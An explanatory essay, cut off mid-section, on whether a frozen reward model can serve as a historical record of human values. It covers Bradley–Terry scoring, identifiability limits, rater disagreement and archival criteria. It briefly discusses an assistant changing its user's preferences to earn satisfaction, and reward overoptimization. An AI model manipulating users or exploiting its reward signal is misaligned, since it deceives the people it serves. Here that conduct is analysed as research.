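# Frozen reward models as a stored record of human values

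## What is a frozen reward model, and why would anyone store values in one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person (the rater) read two responses to the same prompt and recorded which one was better. They adjust the network until, in most comparisons, it scores the rater's choice higher. Developers then use the scores to train language models, a practice known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A frozen reward model is one that nobody trains after a given date, so its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it scores text, stay the same.

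People might keep a frozen reward model for a long time in case powerful AI changes what they want. Somebody may then need to know what people wanted before the change, and the model's weights are one place to look. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the field uses "value" to mean both a numerical estimate of future reward and a moral or ethical principle. Freezing a reward model for this purpose is meant to preserve a record of values in the moral sense, but the model produces only numbers.

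### Preferences that an AI system can change

Most current methods treat human preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the usual practice as training a system to optimize a single static reward function, and examines what follows when preferences change. An AI system can itself cause such changes. In the paper's example, developers have trained an assistant to maximize the future satisfaction of its user, Alice. The assistant can do this by giving her what she wants or by turning her into someone who is easier to satisfy. If it changes her, the later Alice has no complaint, but the initial Alice might have been horrified and called it manipulation if someone had shown her the outcome. The example raises the question of whether such an assistant still counts as aligned.

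This can happen without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the measured quantity, including behaviour that changes the person, if that raises it more easily than improving the service does. The paper compares common practices, such as recommender systems and standard reward modeling, with formal objectives for settings where reward functions can change. It finds that these practices most resemble objectives that actively reward influencing users or that lead to "reward lock-in". This finding concerns incentives, and how strongly any current assistant acts on them is a separate empirical question.

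The most obvious way an AI system might shift people's values is persuasion. A system that can produce many arguments can also produce wrong but extremely convincing ones, and it could do so while sincerely trying to help a user work out what they most want. Technology could also shift values more slowly by changing the world people live in. New powers and entertainments put people in situations their upbringing did not prepare them for, and what they come to want there is partly a product of the technology. In either case, the instruction "serve current human values" does not give the system a fixed target, because its own actions help determine what those values are.

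### A reference point from before the change

AI systems cannot leave human values alone, because in a society made of people and AI systems, each will affect the other whatever anyone intends. A LessWrong comment headed *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* adds that the natural baseline, the values people would have had if the AI systems had never existed, becomes harder to work out over time.

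With a dated reference, one can look up what people judged before a certain year, which is easier than estimating what they would have wanted in a world without AI. But judgments made before a technology existed mostly don't cover it. A reward model of this kind also can't come from a world without AI, because its raters compare the outputs of AI systems. At best, it can come from before AI was powerful enough to change people's values very much. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, preferences also drift both during and after labeling. A frozen model therefore records preferences over a period, including any changes during it.

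Libraries and opinion surveys already record human values, but storing values in weights has two advantages. It is convenient, since developers train reward models anyway and need only keep them. The more important advantage is that weights, unlike a text, can be applied to new questions. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long report on the website of the research organisation Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a person) would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years. According to the report, writing greatly improved the memory of civilizations but carries too little detail. Nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral dilemma created by later technology, because they did not write down enough of their views. A preserved mind, such as an emulated human brain or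 an AI system that had spent a long time discussing edge cases with the people whose values it was to keep, could consider the new dilemma and judge it.

A reward model has a little of this ability. Anyone with the weights can use it to score a case that no rater saw, which isn't possible with an archive of questionnaires. But it cannot ask for a missing fact or give a reason, and nobody spent years explaining the hard cases to it. The argument for minds that people can question therefore applies only partly to reward models.

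Weights are digital data, so the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* that digital data need not decay applies to them in full. The simplest protection is to store several copies of each bit and take a majority vote when reading it. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping over some period and the copies fail independently, the chance of reading the wrong bit falls to about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. More efficient codes give the same protection with much less extra storage. But a fire in the building could destroy all the copies together, so *AGI and Lock-in* also proposes keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy the information.

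Storing values exactly does not by itself keep them from drifting. According to the report, error correction does not protect against changes that arise when a system processes data correctly, and an AI system that acts in the world must keep learning. A frozen reward model avoids this problem because it learns nothing after the freeze, so the same text run through the same software gets the same score in any century. Later readers may still not understand that score as the raters would have, and error correction cannot prevent that.

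### From a rater's choice to a score

Developers cannot write down what people want from a language model as a formula to optimize, so they collect comparisons. Lambert describes this preference data as the proxy signal they use instead.

The developer gives a language model a prompt, such as a request for help with a letter of resignation, and has it write two responses. One is short and courteous, while the other is longer and goes through the writer's grievances. A rater picks the courteous one, and the dataset gains an entry containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

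The scoring network starts as a language model, called the base model, that has already been trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. As it processes a prompt and response, it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the developer adds a small "head" to the base model. The head takes the state at the last piece of the text, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get the score. The courteous letter's score is r_A, and the other letter's is r_B.

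A rule is still needed to connect scores with choices, and reward modeling takes it from a statistical model of 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

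where the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters. Scores of 5 and 4 yield the same prediction as scores of 105 and 104, so a single score read on its own, with nothing to compare it to, has no meaning that the formula supplies.

Training then uses a loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the rater's choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the response the rater chose. The table shows how the loss behaves, and its last column gives the strength of the push on the gap, which equals one minus that probability.

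| Score of chosen response minus score of rejected | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the untrained head scores the courteous letter 0.2 and the angry one 1.2, the gap is −1 and the loss is high. The training algorithm then changes the weights slightly, usually those of the base model as well as the head, to raise the chosen letter's score relative to the other. Comparisons the network gets wrong change the weights much more than those it already predicts with confidence. Over the whole dataset, this amounts to searching for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the data only once, because repeated passes make the network fit the particular examples too closely.

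No one tells the network why the courteous letter was better. The rater may have been thinking of kindness or the risk of a bad reference, or may have liked the shorter text, but the dataset entry is the same in each case.

### From scores to a trained language model

Once trained, the reward model replaces the human rater. A language model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle can run over very many prompts without anyone reading the responses. Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in older reinforcement learning, the game or physical system that produces the reward, except that the reward model is learned from people.

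The language model will eventually produce responses unlike any that the raters saw, and a high score there may no longer go with quality, a failure called overoptimization. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. To compute it, they divide each response's probability under the adjusted model by its probability under the original, take the logarithm, and average over the responses that the adjusted model produces. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the original model answered a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the adjusted model answers "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training maximizes the average score minus the divergence times a constant that the developer chooses.

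The reward model normally stays fixed during a training run of this sort. The idea of storing values is unusual because the model would stay fixed for much longer. An ordinary developer can gather new comparisons and train a new reward model whenever the old one starts to look wrong, but earlier AI systems may by then have influenced the new raters, whose comparisons could complete the loop in the story of Alice. Freezing prevents this, because nothing an AI system does to people after the freeze can change the weights. A narrower problem remains, because if the original raters tended to prefer flattering or manipulative responses, the frozen model will keep giving such responses high scores.

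### Corruption or moral progress

The first objection to freezing a reward model is that a change in values may be an improvement. A reward model fitted to the judgments of European landowners in 1750 would presumably have given low scores to much that their descendants regard as moral progress, and anyone who treated those scores as binding would have called that progress corruption. As the LessWrong comment points out, the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. If people cannot tell which it is, a model that measures only how far their values have moved cannot help them decide whether to go back.

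A January 2024 memo, *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, states the problem more precisely for a future civilization that wants to keep reflecting on its values. The civilization needs to consider many value systems, or it will settle too early on a poor one. It also needs to avoid what the memo calls traps. A trap is a value system that a person has a more than even chance of adopting permanently just by considering it, and that is worth at most 1% of what the person would have reached through perfect reflection. These aims conflict because the best ideas will probably also be hard to consider without adopting, so people would have to tell good ideas from traps without fully considering any of them.

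The memo suggests that one way out is to look at how a person came to be convinced. With good enough tools for examining the brain, one might distinguish someone who followed an argument that seemed sound to them from someone in whom the idea set off a kind of exploit. If that is where the difference lies, a frozen reward model is poorly suited to finding it, because it can give the conclusion a low score but has no information about how anyone reached it. *AGI and Lock-in* offers tests that also look partly at how the judge reached a view. In its account, one sign of drift is that a judgment changes with the order in which the judge hears the arguments. Another is that a less informed version of the same judge, given a short and faithful summary of the new view, is confident that the view breaks a rule that was never supposed to be broken. A frozen model could play a limited part in the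 second kind of test, since one can write out the summary and have the model score it, though a low score could also come merely from unfamiliar subject matter.

The usual reply to the objection is that people can consult a store without obeying it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that, when it faces a new or high-stakes decision, starts up a completely reset copy of the original system and asks for its judgment. The report presents this as a way to keep an institution faithful to its first values, and warns that such methods also suppress changes that most people would hope to undergo, including those that come from reflection and learning. But people who aren't bound by the stored scores can treat a disagreement with present opinion as a reason to stop and ask what happened in between, and they can then decide that their predecessors were wrong.

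This answers the objection that freezing must lock in the morality of one decade. It answers less well the objection that people cannot recognise corruption in their own values, because the people weighing the disagreement may be the ones whose values have shifted, and they may well side with the shift. They can still compare their current values with their earlier ones, which they could not do confidently from memory, because their memory of what they used to care about can change along with what they care about now.

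## What would make it a record of values and not only a fitted proxy?

A frozen reward model helps compare present values with earlier ones only if its weights show what people valued earlier. Researchers sometimes describe a reward model as holding human values in numerical form, and sometimes as a tool that developers fit to recorded choices in order to train another system. Under the second description, its scores need not mean anything more.

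A survey raises the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose that in 2020 an institute asked 3,000 adults to mark, from 0 to 10, how important it is that children obey their parents. It kept every questionnaire, along with the wording, the dates and the way it had picked the respondents. A statistician then fitted a regression to the answers, an equation that predicts a person's answer from their age:

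answer = 3 + 0.05 × age

The equation predicts 5 for a 40-year-old and 6 for a 60-year-old. It gives predictions for people nobody interviewed, which the questionnaires do not provide. But someone with only the numbers 3 and 0.05 could not tell how many people answered or how much they disagreed. A dataset of comparisons is like the questionnaires, and a reward model is like the equation, except that it has billions of coefficients.

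### The argument that the weights are a record

The raters' judgments helped shape the weights. In the example of the two resignation letters, the rater's choice pushed the scores in favour of the courteous letter, and the opposite choice would have pushed them towards the angry one. Training on a whole dataset of such choices leaves a trace of them in the weights, as a shoe leaves a print in mud, whether or not anyone intended it.

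Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, call reward models the "most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". They are contrasting reward models with language models trained with RLHF, whose behaviour reflects the KL penalty and training to refuse some requests as well as the raters' judgments. Neither constraint applies to a reward model. It also scores every response on a single scale, so a researcher can rank any set of responses directly.

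"Most direct" is a relative claim, and the raters' own comparisons record values more directly than a reward model does. Christian and colleagues also call reward models proxies throughout the paper, and they conclude that their results cast doubt on how well these models stand in for complex, context-dependent values. They give the strongest wording for treating reward models as a record of values, but they do not claim that the record is a good one.

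### The argument that they are a proxy

Training selects whatever predicts the raters' choices. If raters usually preferred the more thorough response, and thorough responses were usually longer, then a network that responds to length will reach almost as low a loss as one that responds to thoroughness. The survey equation has the same weakness. Age may predict the answers only because older respondents more often grew up in strict households, and the coefficient would be 0.05 whether or not age itself affected the answers.

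Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, adopt the term "reward model" because it fits how developers use these models, as a target for optimization "rather than an accurate representation of human values". They also list what they call presumptions, premises that RLHF practice relies on without stating them. One is that comparisons between pairs of responses can serve as a basis for human values. Another is that the only preferences in the model are those in the data that the developer collected for it. A stored reward model can be a record of its raters' values only if both are at least roughly true.

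According to the same paper, developers generally consider a reward model good when it is good for the downstream task. Lambert similarly writes in his textbook that researchers study RLHF by how well the resulting model performs at specific skills, not by how well it matches specific values. So if a less faithful reward model trained a better chatbot, a developer would normally keep it over a more faithful one. The usual process gives nobody a reason to check whether reward models are faithful, but this doesn't show that they are unfaithful.

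Lambert also objects to the name "preference model". In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that the phrase wrongly suggests a complete and consistent capture of our values, and he recommends treating these systems as "an incomplete model or toy". He also anticipates chatbot companies training on user behaviour, such as closing the tab halfway through an answer or pressing the button for a new one. A model fitted to those signals would mostly hold information about what keeps people using a product, so anyone who inherits a frozen model would need to know which kind of feedback it was trained on.

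### Can choices show what someone values?

Underneath the engineering lies an older dispute about inferring values from choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise a cluster of views that they call preferentist, including the view that preferences adequately represent human values. Part of their criticism concerns the standard mathematical model of imperfect choice, Boltzmann rationality. In it, the chance that a person picks an option is proportional to e raised to the power of βU, where U is the option's expected utility to the person and β is how reliably they pick what has more of it. With two options this becomes

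P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B)))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with each score r equal to βU. The choices reveal only the product. A score gap of 2 might come from a difference in utility of 2 and a β of 1, or from a much weaker preference of 0.5 that the person applied four times as consistently. The signs are ambiguous too. If someone reliably picked whatever they valued least, both β and the difference in utility would change sign, and the predicted choices would be identical. No one believes that raters behave like this, but the comparisons alone do not rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not rule it out either. To get from choices to values, one has to add an assumption about how people choose.

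Their other criticism would apply even if every rater chose perfectly. A preference is a thin concept because it only ranks one option above another. It may express a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment. People evaluate things using thick concepts, such as honesty, humour or health, which describe a thing as well as approve or disapprove of it. On this account, people construct preferences out of values in three stages. They evaluate the options under several such concepts, weigh the evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. A rater reading the resignation letters might have found one more courteous and the other more candid, and decided that courtesy mattered more when a reference was at stake. The dataset records only which letter the rater chose. Without the reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, we are unlikely to extend the person's preferences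 to new options in a way the person would endorse. That is a serious problem for a frozen reward model, because its main advantage over an archive was that it could score new cases.

Sometimes the weighing stage gives no result. Their example is a person who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to one that offers material security and no political freedom. The person may rank neither option above the other and yet not regard them as equal. A single number per option can't represent this, because one number must be higher or the two must be equal. The stored scores will therefore contain a judgment that the person never made.

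*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that current methods treat preferences as homogeneous and static. Treating them as static is mostly not a problem here, because a dated record is supposed to stay unchanged. Treating them as homogeneous is still a problem. If half of the 40-year-olds in the survey had answered 0 and the other half 10, the equation could predict 5, an answer that none of them gave.

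A defender of the record reading can concede that choices are not values and still use them as evidence, as historians do with wills and account books. Raters' choices are in one way better evidence, since raters were asked a question. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"), and a rater answers something close to the second question. The defender can take the rest of the reply from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who suggest treating human errors as the sensible use of limited time and attention, an approach called resource rationality. This supplies the missing assumption about how people choose and gives more weight to judgments made after longer thought. They also allow that one can read a reward function as the source of preferences, a sum of judgments about features such as helpfulness or aesthetic quality.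 They observe that language models seem to learn the approximate meaning of evaluative words from text. A network built on such a model might then predict choices across thousands of unrelated prompts by responding to something like courtesy, because no shallower pattern would fit them all.

This is enough to refute the claim that choices can't be evidence about values, but it is a weaker defense of treating an actual reward model's scores as such evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a sum of judgments still assumes that people can always trade one value against another, and gives no reasons for the trade. Judging whether an action was helpful also requires working out what the other person was trying to do, which is more than detecting a feature. Standard reward modeling fits the plain Bradley–Terry formula and doesn't use resource rationality, so a later reader who wanted to correct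 for hasty judgments would do better with the original comparisons and a record of how long each one took. And if the network's grasp of courtesy comes from the base model's training text, the raters did not supply everything needed to make sense of their choices.

### What archivists require

Archivists have detailed criteria for when a later reader may rely on a document. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the first part of the standard ISO 15489, defines a record as information that an organization or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, in the course of business or to meet a legal obligation. A record can be in any format, so a file of weights can be one. To count as authoritative evidence, a record should have authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability.

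A record is authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be and that its stated maker and date are correct. A developer could provide much of this proof by publishing a checksum of the weights on the day of the freeze. A checksum is a short string computed from the file that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the file. But authenticity also depends on the label. A file labelled "reward model that this company trained on these comparisons in 2024" could be authentic, while the same file labelled "human values in 2024" would not be. Developers write the guidelines that raters follow, and Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional raters apply those instructions or their own values, so an accurate label might have to mention the instructions before the values.

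Reliability is harder for the weights to meet. ISO asks that readers be able to trust a record as a full and accurate representation of the activities or facts concerned, and that someone with direct knowledge, or a system routinely used for the work, make it at the time or soon afterwards. Each entry in the comparison dataset comes close, since a rater made it while judging. The weights also come out of a routine process, but they fully represent only the outcome of a training run. They don't fully represent the judgments, just as the numbers 3 and 0.05 don't fully represent 3,000 questionnaires.

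In ordinary archival usage, a record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, and freezing a reward model keeps it unaltered. A record is useable if people can find, open and understand it. ISO also treats metadata, which describes a record's context, content, structure and later handling, as an essential part of any record. A file of weights does not list the raters, their instructions or when they worked, and Lambert and colleagues note that developers do not always document or share how they adjusted for differences between raters.

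The standard was written for organizations that must prove what they did. Under it, a questionnaire would count as proof that a woman answered 7, but not that she valued obedience. A record of values in the fuller sense combines a record of judgments with an inference from those judgments to values, and either part can fail on its own.

### Five tests

The two readings and the archivists' requirements yield five tests for a frozen reward model. The table applies them first to the survey.

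| Test | Question | The questionnaires | The equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does it reproduce what people judged? | They contain the answers | It gives averages, and individual answers scatter around them |
| Dependence | Would it be different if those people had judged differently? | Yes, answer by answer | Yes, unless the statistician took a coefficient from elsewhere |
| Robustness | If someone pushes the score up, does the thing it stands for rise too? | There is no score to push up | No. A town could raise its predicted average by attracting pensioners |
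| Coverage with known limits | Can a reader tell which cases rest on actual judgments? | Yes, from the list of respondents | No. It predicts 13 out of 10 for a person aged 200 |
| Legibility | Can a later reader tell what people judged, and why? | The answers, yes, but the reasons only if the form asked | Only with a note of what the numbers measure |

A record needs fidelity, but not perfect fidelity. A blurred photograph of a crowd is still evidence of roughly how many people came, if the viewer can see the blur. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with human judgments about 60 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a reader who knows this can allow for the disagreement.

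A reward model that matches its raters' judgments is worth little as a record of them unless its scores would have been different had the raters judged differently. A painter who had never visited a town might paint it correctly by luck, but nobody would consult the painting to find out whether the church had a tower. People consult photographs for this because the tower would not be in the picture if it had not been there. A reward model could likewise agree with its raters because the base model already leaned the same way, in which case the raters could have judged otherwise without much effect on the scores. Christian and colleagues found that reward models with similar training objectives differ substantially, which is one reason to doubt the presumption about the source of the preferences.

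A reward model has to be robust to serve as an optimization target, but it can fail through overoptimization and still describe its raters' choices well, just as the survey equation still describes the 2020 answers after a town attracts pensioners. When a language model trained against the reward model produces a response that scores very highly but that the raters would have rejected, this reveals an error in what the weights store. It then matters whether the error affects familiar cases or only text unlike anything the raters saw. Even readers who only consult the scores need some robustness if they search for the top one. Someone who generates a thousand answers to a moral question and keeps the highest-scoring one, to learn what the raters would have liked best, is also optimizing against the model.

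A record can be narrow, as a diary of a single week is still a good record of that week, but readers need to know where its coverage ends. This is obvious with the questionnaires, because a person whom nobody interviewed has no form. A reward model, however, scores any text, and its score for a question that no rater considered looks just like the others. Unless the model can signal that a text is outside its training distribution, readers have to learn the limits from another source, such as a description of the prompts.

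How legible a record must be depends on what the reader wants from it. An undeciphered clay tablet may well be a record of grain deliveries, but no one can use it to find out who delivered what until someone can read it. Frozen weights are more usable, because anyone with the right software can submit two responses and see which one scores higher. That may be enough for a reader who wants to know which response the raters would have picked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism applies when the reader wants to know what the raters valued, because that requires recovering the concepts behind their choices, either from inside the network or from documents kept with it.

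## What do the weights keep and lose of the raters' judgments?

Even if a developer had unlimited comparisons for every prompt, and training found the weights that predict them best, many different sets of scores would predict exactly the same choices. Anyone checking how faithfully a frozen model records the raters' judgments therefore needs to know which features of its scores those judgments could have determined.

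### Scores that fit the same choices

Only score gaps matter in the Bradley–Terry formula, and raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Someone could therefore add 100 to every score under the resignation prompt and take 7 from every score under a prompt about headaches without changing any prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, gives the general rule. Two reward functions r and r′ predict the same preferences whenever

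r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and f is any function of the prompt alone.

So if a frozen model gives the courteous letter a 3 and a careful answer about headaches a 5, that doesn't show that the raters thought more highly of the medical answer, because no rater compared the two. The model has to give each response a score, but the comparisons don't determine the offset between prompts. The zero point is also a convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the developers shifted all the scores so that responses written by their own raters averaged 0.

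Within one prompt, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one response over the other. If raters pick the courteous letter three times out of four, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or 1.10. But, as in the Boltzmann model, a wide gap can come from consistent choices as well as from strong preferences. If 99% of raters choose a recipe without a typo over the same recipe with one, the gap is 4.60, though hardly any of them care much. The same raters might split 60 to 40 over advice on ending a marriage, which matters far more to them, and the gap would be only 0.41.

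*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out such ambiguities formally. It treats a source of data as a function that turns the true reward function into data, and groups the reward functions that would produce the same data. No amount of data from that source can tell the reward functions in a group apart. The paper's setting is an agent that takes a series of steps and collects a reward at each, while people compare stretches of its behaviour.

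| What people compare | What unlimited comparisons leave open |
|---|---|
| Any stretches of behaviour, with errors as in the Bradley–Terry model | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Whole episodes from the start, with the same kind of errors | Rewards for steps that never come up, how the total is spread over the steps, and one constant shared by all episodes |
| Any stretches of behaviour, without errors | Rewards for impossible steps and the scale; in some settings, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

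Raters who sometimes make errors reveal more about how much better one answer is than raters who never do. If everyone always picks A over B, the data are the same whether A is slightly better or vastly better. If some people pick B, how often they do so shows how close the two are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on people making exactly the kind of errors the model assumes, and on unlimited data. Real datasets often have only one judgment of each pair, so the network has to estimate these frequencies by treating similar pairs as repeats of each other.

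The second row is the closest to chatbot data, since raters judge whole responses. Choices between whole letters, for example, do not show how much of a letter's score comes from its opening and how much from its ending. Chatbot comparisons also determine less about the scores than the row indicates. Skalse and colleagues allow people to compare episodes with different beginnings, which leaves one constant undetermined across all episodes. When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, a separate constant is undetermined for each prompt.

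In Skalse and colleagues' framework, an ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function in the group leads to the same result. The constants are harmless for training a language model, because reward functions that differ only by f(x) have the same best language model under the KL penalty. But they are a problem for a historian who wants to know how much more people cared about one matter than another. The developer has no reason to collect the extra judgments that would determine the constants.

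### When raters disagree

So far the raters could have been one person who judges inconsistently. Now suppose that 60% of the raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Each rater picks the response they value more.

Average value of A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

Average value of B = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

B is well ahead on average, if it makes sense to compare strength of feeling between people. But the developer collects only choices, which favour A 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores therefore put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, and a language model trained on them would learn to give A.

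The dataset doesn't show that the people who chose A had only a weak preference. If they had valued B at 0.1, B's average would have been 0.46 and A would have won on average too, but every recorded choice would have been the same. The choices would also look the same if all the raters were alike and found the responses so close that each of them picked A 60% of the time. A gap of 0.405 is therefore consistent with both a sharply divided population and an almost indifferent one.

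*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model as input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of judgments that favour it over each alternative, averaged across the alternatives.

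If A and B are the only responses, this is the same as a majority vote. But suppose there is also a response C, which the 60% value at 0 and the 40% value at 0.5. The larger group then ranks the responses in the order A, B, C, and the smaller group ranks them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
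| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest Borda count, although A beats both other responses head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failings of the Borda rule. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A. This predicts that raters will choose A over B 42% of the time, but in the data they did so 60% of the time. The stored order of A and B has changed because of what else the raters compared, even though nobody's opinion of either response has changed. In this case the change happens to favour the response with the higher average value, though the data still don't record how strongly raters feel.

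The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs from a fixed list, and a scoring function that can take any value for each item. Chatbot data meet none of these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that election candidates are separate items, whereas possible responses form a vast structured space, and the language model that writes them changes while the developer collects data. The theorem therefore shows what pooling tends to do, but does not predict the scores of any actual reward model.

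Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the tendency in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its number. Each option from 0.8 upwards was worth twice its number in half the judgments and nothing in the other half, so its average value was still its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average, because the options above 0.8 lost about half their comparisons with those below.

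The order of the scores matches the order of average values if the differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind for every response. The two orders differ when a particular group consistently cares about a particular thing. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the American aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score that information lower, which greatly harms the few who need it. No method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving little weight to extreme feelings can be an advantage, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences may be dangerous.

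The date of a judgment is also hidden context, which matters for a model meant to represent a period. Suppose 60% of the judgments on some question came from the early years of the period and favoured A, while the rest came after opinion had reversed and favoured B. Training on all of them would again produce a gap of 0.405 in favour of A, with no sign of the reversal.

### Instructions, raters and reasons

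The raters' written instructions can affect the weights only through the comparisons. In Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, released with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest response for about half of the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and another on both together. They tested how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

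| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The 25.1% figure comes from merging answers to two different questions and reflects neither instruction. Someone who had only the third model's weights could not tell that there had been two questions.

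Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a partial remedy: a model that represents disagreement by giving each response a range of possible values. In one version, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model was trained on the helpfulness half of the data, and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness half. The figure fell to 53% on the combined data, and the model still predicted helpfulness judgments about as well as the standard one. Later readers could use such weights to see where the raters' judgments conflicted, but not who disagreed or why.

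Instructions to raters can also differ from what the developer wants. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the developers say is what they really cared about. A historian who inferred the developers' ranking of these values from the stored scores would therefore reverse the order.

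The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and ScaleAI, choosing people who did well on a test of how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they spotted harmful text. These raters ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Most prompts came from customers, so the raters had to guess what someone else wanted. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project, used raters whom the researchers hired and trained themselves. The 21 who answered an optional survey varied in age, nationality and education but were more likely to be white and American. A few dozen paid workers can judge summaries well, but they are a poor sample of what people in general valued at the time.

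Some disagreement disappears before anyone trains a model. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, developers typically check how often raters agree with each other and with experts, and keep only those who often agree with the experts. The dataset can then show less disagreement than the population it came from. How much less is hard to say. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not seem to have raised agreement in that case.

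The weights often lose the strength of a judgment as well. Lambert and colleagues describe how developers commonly reduce a ranking or a set of ratings to a chosen and a rejected response, ignoring how far apart the two were. The raters' reasons are usually missing too, as they were for the resignation letters.

Some datasets record a language model's judgments instead of a person's. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) audited five open preference datasets that developers often use, including UltraFeedback, where the choices are based on ratings by GPT-4. The team also scored every pair with a separate reward model, which rated the recorded choice higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs in four of the five datasets. The disagreements show that many recorded choices were close calls, mistakes, or based on a standard the reward model did not share, though the reward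 model makes errors too, so they don't show which side was wrong. The weights of a model trained on these choices do not distinguish these cases.

### What else the scores respond to

Besides losing information, a reward model can pick up tendencies that nobody meant to teach it. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured this in two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One was trained on several datasets about text quality, and the other on those datasets plus 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. A version of GPT-4 labeled every dialogue for two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 unintended ones, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same.

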